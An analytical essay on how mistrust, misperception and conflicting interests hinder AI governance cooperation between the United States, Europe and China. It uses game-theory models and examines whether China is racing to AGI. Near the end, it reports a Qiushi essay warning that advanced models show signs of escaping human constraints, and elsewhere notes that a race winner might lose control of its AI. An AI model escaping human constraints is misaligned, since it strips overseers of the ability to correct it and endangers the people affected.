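# Mistrust and misperception as barriers to cooperation on AI governance between the United States, Europe and China

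## How mistrust and misperception could block agreement on AI

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments make most of it at home, but AI systems and their failures cross borders. The United States, Europe and China have each said that some of the risks call for cooperation. *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, a 2023 magazine essay by Miranda Gabbott, cites a Biden administration research strategy with "international collaboration" among its pillars and a paper in which the Chinese government asked for an international agreement on AI ethics. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) quotes similar promises from China's State Council in 2017 and the British government in 2018.

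The United States, Europe and China also doubt one another's sincerity. Officials may be wrong about what their counterparts want, in which case better information might make an agreement possible. But if they understand each other correctly and want incompatible things, better information helps much less and may even make them less willing to compromise.

### What there is to agree on

Most candidates for agreement are narrow and practical. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who helps to run a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers "strategic mutual trust" between China and the United States over AI unrealistic for now and proposes smaller steps: exchanging information about AI failures and accidents, baseline safety principles for high-risk uses, technical talks on misuse, and channels for a crisis. Under an incident-warning scheme,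 a government whose AI system had failed dangerously would tell the others before the same fault affected them or they misinterpreted it. Shared safety tests would come earlier, when a developer checks a model for dangerous abilities before release.

Limits on military AI are harder to agree on, since each state may gain from automating its own targeting and attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that states could all still lose by it, because events may move faster than human judgement can follow and a small clash could grow before anyone has decided that it should. Technical standards already have a forum in the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization. In 2020, North American, European and East Asian countries made up 22 of its 28 participants, so a standard that those regions accept is already close to being an international one.

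### Mistrust, misperception and conflicting interests

Mistrust is the expectation that another party will break its side of an arrangement or exploit restraint. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-International Relations, describes it as the belief that the other side "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Xiao describes how this appears in AI policy. Both governments worry about losing control of military AI and about misuse of generative models, yet each judges any joint initiative first by whether it gives the other side an advantage. Mistrust can be justified, for example when a government has watched a rival break a promise.

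Misperception is a false belief about another party's aims, abilities, values or view of oneself. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, citing researchers at Georgetown University, write that the figures widely reported in the United States for Chinese public spending on AI research may be wrong by a factor of ten. People can also be wrong in their second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what somebody else believes or wants. A government might judge its rival's plans correctly without knowing how the rival interprets the government's own plans.

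A conflict of interest remains even when all sides are fully informed. The clearest AI case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some writers expect that the first state to build it will dominate all others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that at most one party could win such a race. If Washington and Beijing both want that dominance, and both know it, they are in conflict even though neither has misread the other.

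Other scholars define mistrust and misperception differently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, two economists who model conflict, define mistrust in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024) as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. They define misperception as faulty observation of the adversary's actions, and misunderstanding as uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how far it trusts you. So the same quarrel can count as misperception in one literature and as mistrust in another.

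Diplomatic disputes can involve both misperception and conflicting interests. Gabbott reports that in June 2023 Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, met the American secretary of state and blamed Washington's "wrong perception" of China for the tension between the two countries. At the same meeting, he demanded that the United States stop "suppressing" Chinese technology. Better information would resolve the tension if misperception were its only cause, but American officials may understand China perfectly well and still want to slow it down.

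### The claim that misunderstanding matters more than people suppose

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, a group of researchers from Britain and China, state the hopeful view most directly. They argue that misunderstandings between cultures and regions do more to undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. They trace the mistrust between the United States and China to a history of political tension, which they treat as real, and to a difference in philosophical traditions. They think observers exaggerate this difference by assuming that "Eastern" and "Western" values are irreconcilable and seldom checking whether they are.

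The idea that mistrust can block cooperation is older than AI. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policymakers draw wrong inferences about each other's motives. It also argues that a country's own leaders may have reasons to encourage distrust of a foreign enemy. In such cases, a false belief can survive because someone benefits from it, and attempts to correct it will meet resistance.

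The 2020 thesis is a claim about proportion. Testing it would require measuring how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding, how much comes from real disagreement, and what people believe the balance to be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues measured none of these. They drew on published literature and on a workshop on cross-cultural trust that they convened in July 2019. The participants came from Cambridge and Bath, from universities in Hong Kong, Beijing, Shanghai and Japan, and from two research institutions in China. No American university appears in the list, which is a real gap because American mistrust of China is a large part of the argument. The organisers themselves say that the group should not be taken to represent its regions. Scholars who travel to a meeting about building trust are also probably inclined to think that trust can grow.

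Several participants knew of events on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese attendees. This is good evidence of mistrust, but it doesn't establish whether the mistrust was mistaken. Chinese scholars also reported that Chinese impressions of "Western" societies tend to come from the United States alone, an error that leaves Europe's different rules and attitudes unnoticed.

The claim also varies in strength across the paper. The full comparison appears only in the abstract. In the body, mistrust is "at least partly fuelled" by misunderstandings and misperceptions, and in the conclusion misunderstandings "may play an important role". The weaker versions are easy to accept, but the comparison in the abstract is better read as an informed judgement.

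The thesis's proponents also accept that there are deep and lasting disagreements over how the individual, society and the state should relate, how closely civilian, private and military sectors should work together, and particular matters of social policy. They add that parties can sometimes accept the same rule for different reasons, which philosophers call overlapping consensus. More importantly, they acknowledge that power relations and political tensions are probably significant barriers too, but leave their analysis to others. They therefore compare misunderstanding with disagreement about values, but not with rivalry, which is what most people who doubt the prospects of a US-China agreement have in mind.

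### The security dilemma

Two states can become rivals even when neither wants to harm the other. The standard account of how this happens, known as the security dilemma, comes largely from the American political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each must protect itself, and many of the steps it takes to do so make other states less safe.

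His example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. British ministers saw clearly that a strong German navy would threaten Britain, but they often overlooked how much the British navy already threatened Germany's trade and colonies.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not know they are in it. Suppose a state arms for defence. Its leaders know they mean no harm, and they assume the other side knows it too. When the other side arms in reply, they conclude that it must be planning aggression. Jervis finds this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the North Atlantic treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson used a biblical line, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth," to dismiss the fears of any country that felt threatened.

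In a later essay, *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) judged that states are on balance more likely to overestimate the hostility of others than to underestimate it. Part of the reason is that a new weapon or an occupied territory makes news, while a withdrawal can go unnoticed, as the Soviet departure from Finland after the Second World War largely did in Washington. But states also underestimate hostility, and that error can do more harm. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

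Both errors are easier to make with AI. Satellites can count missiles and aircraft, but AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and assessments of what a given system can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government assessing a rival's AI programme therefore has less information than an admiral had about a rival fleet in 1910, and it may fear a much more sudden shift in power.

But not every spiral of hostile moves is a security dilemma. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) tests for one by asking whether much of the conflict would have gone away if each side had been able to discern the other's motives. If so, the interaction between the states created the conflict; otherwise, it mostly revealed a clash that already existed. He also describes an intermediate case, a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but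 no arrangement can make both feel safe, for instance because each feels secure only with the larger army. If Washington and Beijing each feel secure only with a clear lead in AI, they are in a deep security dilemma, and even perfect knowledge of each other's motives would not resolve it.

Jervis was wary of the diagnosis's appeal. He calls it a "no fault" argument, in which everyone and no one is to blame. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls reading Jervis's 2001 article three or four times before he realised, to his astonishment, that the man most closely linked with the security dilemma did not think it had caused the Cold War.

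### Two games

A simple game-theory model shows when a false belief does damage and when it makes no difference. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. One state's payoff is 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Their order matches the preferences in the Stag Hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they all wait for the stag but lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. This is also called an assurance game, because each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so.

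Let *p* be the probability that the other state shows restraint. Restraint yields 4 if the other state also shows restraint and 0 if it races, so its average yield is 4*p*. Racing yields 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, so its average yield is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is above 2/3.

Now suppose the true probability is 0.8 but the government believes it is 0.5. At 0.8, the expected payoff is 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. At 0.5, it is 2.0 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so the government races. It does so because it underestimates the chance that the other side will show restraint, not because it reasons badly or wants to dominate.

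| Chance that the other restrains | Restrain | Race, if racing alone pays 3 | Race, if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The mistaken belief can also become self-fulfilling. If the other state has the same payoffs and learns that its rival puts the chance at only 0.5, it will expect the rival to race. Its best reply is then to race as well, which yields 2 instead of 0, so the 0.8 chance no longer holds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a similar game in which each player is either a normal type, who would prefer peace, or a bad type, who always takes the hostile action. If either player thinks the other is sufficiently likely to be a bad type, the only equilibrium is for both to choose hostility, even if both are normal. With the payoffs above, this happens when that perceived probability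 exceeds one third.

Researchers disagree about how common such tragedies are. Kydd concluded that spirals between states that want only security probably make up a small share of real conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that his result depends on the game being played only once. When the players meet repeatedly and neither knows how the other saw its last move, needless conflict can stay frequent even as misread moves become very rare.

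Governments can also change the payoffs instead of trying to change beliefs. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. If restraining alone had a payoff of 1 instead of 0, because the state kept enough of a margin to catch up, the required probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Inspection has a similar effect because it gives warning of cheating, although how to verify limits on AI is a hard subject in itself. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones also helps, because a single betrayal then does little harm.

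If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing now yields 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by cooperating. Correcting its belief from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore doesn't change its decision to race. The correction only raises the payoff it expects from racing from 3.5 to 4.4, because the rival now looks more likely to hold back.

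That result holds for a single play. Jervis notes that if the game repeats indefinitely, it comes to resemble the Stag Hunt, because a state that exploits its partner now puts later cooperation at risk, and expectations matter again. Some AI issues are probably closer to a repeated game and others to a single play. Standards committees and incident warnings go on for years, while a race to AGI might happen only once if the winner's lead lasted.

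The two games differ in whether racing alone is worth more than joint restraint. Much of the disagreement over AI rivalry is about how much racing alone is worth. Those who expect the first state with AGI to dominate the rest value it very highly. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to value it less: the winner might lose control of what it had built, and some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead within a short time. A government can therefore understand its rival correctly and still misjudge the value of winning. It would then need a more accurate view of the technology, which cross-cultural understanding can't provide.

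### Three questions

Any dispute over AI among the three powers raises the questions of what each side believed, whether the belief was false, and whether correcting it would have changed what anyone did. Jervis explains why these questions are hard to answer.

To find out what leaders believed, researchers have to separate their real views from the ones they want others to think they hold. Officials who call a rival aggressive may believe it, or may want a larger budget. The subject of a belief also matters. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguishes errors about capabilities from errors about intentions, and includes errors about third states as well as the adversary. Europe is often the third state when the United States and China disagree over AI.

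Whether a government's belief about a rival was false can remain unclear even after the archives open, because records cannot prove intentions with certainty and most such beliefs are probabilities. If a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will race, and the rival holds back, the estimate may still have been sound, since a single outcome cannot show whether it was.

Commentary most often skips the question of whether misperception changed what governments did. Jervis asks it of the two world wars and gets different answers. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought sooner, but war would still have come because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. In 1914 the governments expected a short war, and they might well have held back if they had known it would last four years.

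Americans widely reported figures for Chinese spending on AI research that may well have been wrong by a factor of ten. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues name no budget, law or negotiation that the figures affected, so the example does not show whether the right number would have changed anything.

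## The belief that China is racing the United States to AGI

In an assurance game, a government that is sure its rival will race has no reason to hold back. Many American officials and technology executives are sure that China is racing to AGI, so it matters whether they are right. This is hard to judge because people use "AI race" to mean at least four things: companies competing for customers, armed forces competing for better weapons, China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a drive by the Chinese state to build AGI first and so dominate other countries permanently. The first three are easy to document. The fourth is disputed, and people who assert it often cite evidence for the other three.

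### Four meanings of "AI race"

Nobody seriously disputes that American and Chinese AI companies are competing for the same customers. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have done especially well with open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that this success had already changed American companies' decisions, including OpenAI's, about releasing their own open models.

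Both governments also fund a real military competition. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to the online AI publication Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Elsa Kania, writing in Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, found that Beijing wanted AI to support command decisions and defence equipment, but said that turning civilian breakthroughs into military ones would not be straightforward. These military uses don't require AGI, and an army can want better targeting software without wanting or expecting a machine that does all intellectual work.

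The 2030 goal comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the text available in English within two weeks. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, for some of it to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. None of the three steps mentions AGI. The plan's stated reasons include an ageing population, environmental limits and the need for a new source of growth.

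An American reader could still find plenty in the plan to worry about. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, wanted a "first-mover advantage", and listed national defence among the plan's purposes. The translators differed in emphasis. Rogier Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has one clear objective and this was closer to a child's Christmas list, with little on how to achieve any of it except by spending. He thought it would be wrong either to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination or to dismiss it as paperwork. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a science ministry trying to stay relevant while private companies did the important work. Kania took the rivalry more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States. But even she described national competitiveness across many technologies, and did not mention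 a contest to build one decisive system.

The fourth claim combines three assertions: that China is aiming at AGI, that the state leads the effort, and that the state wants lasting dominance. Each could be true without the others. For instance, a Chinese company might pursue AGI for profit while the government cared mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals.

### How the claim took hold in Washington

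American fears of losing an AI race began with the 2017 plan. Transformer quotes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest with the space race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the race narrative, like a real race, could raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. But they thought the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement that it meant to lead.

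In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the United States had to win the AI competition with China. It warned that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" (Washington Times, 2021). The commissioners wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. They based their argument on commercial, military and scientific rivalry.

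AGI became central to the debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, it became common among people working on AI policy in Washington to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that no rival could ever overturn. Anyone who accepts all of this will see coming second as permanent defeat. Two widely read essays from 2024 developed this thinking. In one, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, favoured a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep the best chips from its rivals. In the other, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implied that it had not yet fully done so.

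The forecast was soon restated as a claim about the present. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress on China, and all twelve members voted for the report. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would put the project ahead of other orders. One member, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The report is nearly 800 pages long, but it discusses AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it, and it offers no evidence of a Chinese programme. The members also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so they may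 have known more than they published, but outsiders cannot check this.

By early 2025 the proposal had a receptive audience. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners that February, noted that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration planned much AI regulation.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. But several administration officials didn't mean a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. The policies matched this definition: fewer regulations, faster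 building of data centres, more government purchases of AI, and exports of American systems to as many countries as possible.

The Biden and Trump administrations both saw a race with China, but some of Biden's officials thought it was a race to AGI, while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought it was a race for market share. The chip rules reflect the same difference. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed that the next few years will decide who dominates the world.

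### What companies gained from the argument

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, gives the fullest account of how companies used the race narrative. Liu, a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center, drew on it for the Transformer article. Hashim edits Transformer, and ÓhÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

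Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), which also funds the Tarbell Center. The foundation gives money to reduce catastrophic risks, so a reader might expect the people it supports to favour the regulation that the race argument is used to oppose. But it also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Liu names among the likely influences on Biden's China policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Liu discloses all this in the article. The funding is a reason to read the article with some care, but it doesn't consistently favour one side of the debate.

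Some of the executives who warned about China's AI progress also sought or won government money. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and asked for billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies warned about China and sold to the Pentagon in the same years, but that doesn't prove the warnings won the contracts, since the Pentagon might have wanted the software anyway.

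American technology companies have also cited China in debates over regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2025 OpenAI's suggestions to the administration for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, from data centres to the use of copyrighted material for training. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

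The campaign against California's SB 1047 is the best-documented test of the argument's influence. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

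But some of the opponents' arguments had nothing to do with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes critics who worried about the bill's effect on open models, because developers cannot control what others do with a model after downloading it. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist at Stanford, thought the bill would "stifle innovation". Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already accepted amendments that limited key requirements to models still under the developer's control. Newsom himself objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Responsible Statecraft also found ordinary economic arguments throughout the campaign, and suggested that appeals to national security work best at the national level, where they can make regulation look unpatriotic. The China argument was probably one of several that hurt the bill, and the bill might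 well have failed without it.

Two other studies reach similar conclusions about whom the narrative serves. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, calls the merging of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on officials and policy commentators, who treat AI as a security matter because the same systems have civilian and military uses. These explanations are compatible, because officials already inclined to see a threat will listen to a company that describes one.

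The companies have also cited the race in support of opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot catch up, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling them. They can't both be right about what beating China requires, and each has recommended the policy that suits its business or its outlook. That is a good reason to discount what any company says about the race, but it isn't evidence that China isn't racing, since a claim that serves a company's interests can still be true.

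### Chinese plans, money and computing power

The most direct evidence of China's aims is what its government has published and funded. The AI+ Initiative, which Liu calls the country's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries, as the 2015 Internet+ programme did with the internet, and its most urgent aims are to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The economic planning agency, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries competed over electricity without expecting the first to generate it to dominate the others.

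The five-year plan of March 2026 commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads this cautious wording as a sign that the government has not settled on any one approach. The Chinese term is broader than the English one. It translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses rather than a single machine that overtakes humanity.

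Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over about the next five years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke write that in 2025 most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that current methods were probably not enough to reach it. Prominent scientists shared these doubts. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both believe that true AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world. A government that took their advice would have little reason to devote all its AI resources to ever larger language models.

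The evidence from funding is similar, although the comparisons are rough. Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, had raised about $2 billion from investors, including through its stock market listing. Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These two figures are a poor guide to national totals, because large Chinese companies such as Alibaba pay for AI out of their own revenue. But American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Chinese spending did not come close.

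Public spending is harder to establish, and American estimates of it have a poor record. Wang's claim that China was outspending the United States three to one should be grouped with the estimates that Georgetown researchers thought might be wrong by a factor of ten. Errors that large can make the country that is behind appear to be ahead. The missile gap of the late 1950s began with a similar error. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but later intelligence found that it had four when the United States had dozens.

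Control of computing power is probably the best single indicator of whether a state is racing to AGI. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a state that badly wanted AGI but was short of chips would gather the ones it had. Liu found no concerted effort by Beijing to do so. If anything, the legal changes of 2025 went the other way. A law passed that April promised private companies stronger rights, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke took as a signal that the state was loosening its control.

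China's behaviour also fits badly with a plan for lasting dominance. The government supports open models, and Chinese companies publish systems close to the best in the world. A state that expected one system to give it permanent power would be unlikely to let its rivals download the latest version. Rendall and colleagues compare the situation with the nuclear arms race and find far less secrecy and control over the technology.

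### The case that China is racing

ÓhÉigeartaigh uses evidence of this kind to argue, in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that some of them believe what they say. His account of the story's origins is persuasive, but the story could still turn out to be partly true, even if it began as a sales pitch.

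The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say openly that they are pursuing AGI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors reply that these companies spend a fraction of what Western laboratories do, and that China has no Manhattan Project for AGI. But the United States has none either. Its private companies want to build AGI, and its government helps them with energy, contracts and light regulation. If that counts as racing, then the Chinese companies are racing too, with fewer resources, since they also want AGI and their government has tried to increase their supply of data and computing power.

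The spending figures are also ambiguous. China may spend less on giant models because its leaders don't want AGI, or because American export controls have left its companies short of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Transformer that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for labs with fewer chips and less capital. If she is right, a large new supply of chips might lead them to spend more on giant models.

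In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. The Lowy Institute describes the Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" and expects them to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence. An American official could therefore worry about Chinese AGI without believing that Beijing has ordered anyone to build it. This is the most practical objection to the "dangerous fiction" thesis, because if the United States slowed down alone, Chinese companies might take the lead whatever their government intended.

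The Lowy paper doesn't conclude that the United States must race, because if Chinese laboratories can follow within months, being first probably won't bring lasting dominance. The United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself either. An American lead would bring lasting dominance only if it became decisive almost at once. The closer China is, the more reason there is to watch it, but the weaker the argument that coming second means permanent defeat.

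Public documents also have limits as evidence. A government that had decided to race for dominance would have good reasons not to announce it, and the decision might be recent. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public", and pointed to a contrary NBC News report from a year earlier about growing Chinese talk of superintelligence. But a national AGI programme would be hard to keep secret, because it would divert chips, electricity and many of the country's best engineers from ordinary use.

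The most recent official evidence is a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on the practical challenges facing global AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. This view is very different from the comparison of AI to electricity, and it suggests that at least some people who can publish in the Party's main journal now take seriously the prospect of very powerful AI arriving soon. That weakens the 2025 finding that Chinese advisers did not expect it soon.

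The *Qiushi* essay warned about losing control of AI. A state races for dominance only if it expects to control what it builds, so a Party that believed the warning would value winning less, since the winner might be the first to be harmed. A hawk could still cite the essay as evidence that China has recognized the importance of AGI, as Aschenbrenner predicted. One essay doesn't establish what the leadership thinks, and governments have built technologies they feared before.

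Leading Chinese companies are aiming at AGI, and the state has begun to name it as something to explore. But there is little sign that the state leads the effort, and even less that it seeks AGI for lasting dominance. On the public evidence, it is fair to call a state-led race to lasting dominance a "fiction", but the word is too strong for the claim that Chinese companies want AGI and their government would like them to do well.

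### Whether the truth would have changed American policy

Knowing all this from the beginning would have mattered more to some American officials than to others. Sacks and Krishnan already doubted that AGI was near and wanted American companies to win markets, so proof that Beijing was not pursuing AGI would not have changed their policy. Better information about China would also have changed little for the companies that used the race as a sales pitch, because the pitch could work even if it was false.

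The belief probably mattered more under Biden. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with the president's senior team came back to China, and that the team had designed its moves to keep China from winning on AI. Officials with that outlook might have made different choices if they had thought Beijing was mainly trying to modernise its factories. But they also had military and other reasons to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, and the first broad chip controls came a month before ChatGPT.

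The belief has a clearer effect on cooperation. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. People who believe China is racing for dominance can dismiss its scientists' safety warnings as a trick to slow America down, even though those warnings are the evidence most likely to change their minds.

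### How a false belief could make itself true

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh worried in 2018 that talk of a race could help to start one. If American officials come to believe that China is racing to AGI, they might fund their own laboratories, cut China off from chips and announce that the United States intends to win. Chinese officials, who had mostly thought of AI as an industrial technology, might then conclude that the United States is less likely to show restraint and that the country closest to AGI thinks it is worth a great deal. They might shift money and chips towards AGI and make more of the work secret. American officials could then take this as proof that China had been racing all along.

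The assurance game's invented payoffs show why the second lesson may do more damage than the first. With those payoffs, Beijing does best to hold back if its estimate of the chance of American restraint, *p*, is above 2/3. An American announcement can push *p* below 2/3, but a credible promise could raise it again.

Now suppose Beijing also begins to suspect that AGI would bring dominance, which would make racing alone worth 5 instead of 3. If Beijing gives this a probability of *q*, the expected value of racing alone is 3(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, or 3 + 2*q*. Racing then yields *p*(3 + 2*q*) + 2(1 − *p*) overall, and restraint still yields 4*p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is greater than 2/(3 − 2*q*).

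| Chance Beijing gives to AGI bringing dominance (*q*) | Chance of American restraint it needs before restraining itself |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.67 |
| 0.25 | above 0.80 |
| 0.4 | above 0.91 |
| 0.5 or more | no chance is high enough |

At *q* = 0.25, Beijing would be at the threshold of racing even if it were 80 per cent sure of American restraint. At 0.5, even complete trust would not keep it from racing, so better relations between the two governments could not fix the problem. American speeches about decisive advantage could raise *q* whether or not they are true, because Chinese officials assume that Americans know more about the frontier of the technology.

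The speeches may not lead China to race. Chinese officials may dismiss them as marketing, as the American intelligence official did with Altman's. They may lack the chips to respond, or they may decide that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to win by building it, which would lower the value of racing alone.

Chinese policy has so far moved only part of the way toward a race, most clearly in the contest over technology controls. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball, in which each new American restriction leads Beijing to seek more leverage, possibly even over Taiwan. The escalation is real, but so far it concerns chips and trade more than AGI.

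The March 2026 plan mentioned general AI eight months after the Action Plan declared a race for dominance, so China may have been reacting to that declaration. A simpler explanation also fits the timing: Chinese models had become good enough for planners to take the idea seriously. China has also taken steps that point away from a race. In February 2025, its main AI safety researchers and policy experts, with government support, formed an association as a counterpart to the safety institutes abroad, and in July Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance.

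The most direct evidence for the mechanism is an anecdote. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out, and a Chinese participant in one meeting said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, the first visible sign will probably be the Chinese government gathering its scarce chips in one place, which Liu looked for and did not find.

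## American chip export controls and the accusations of model copying

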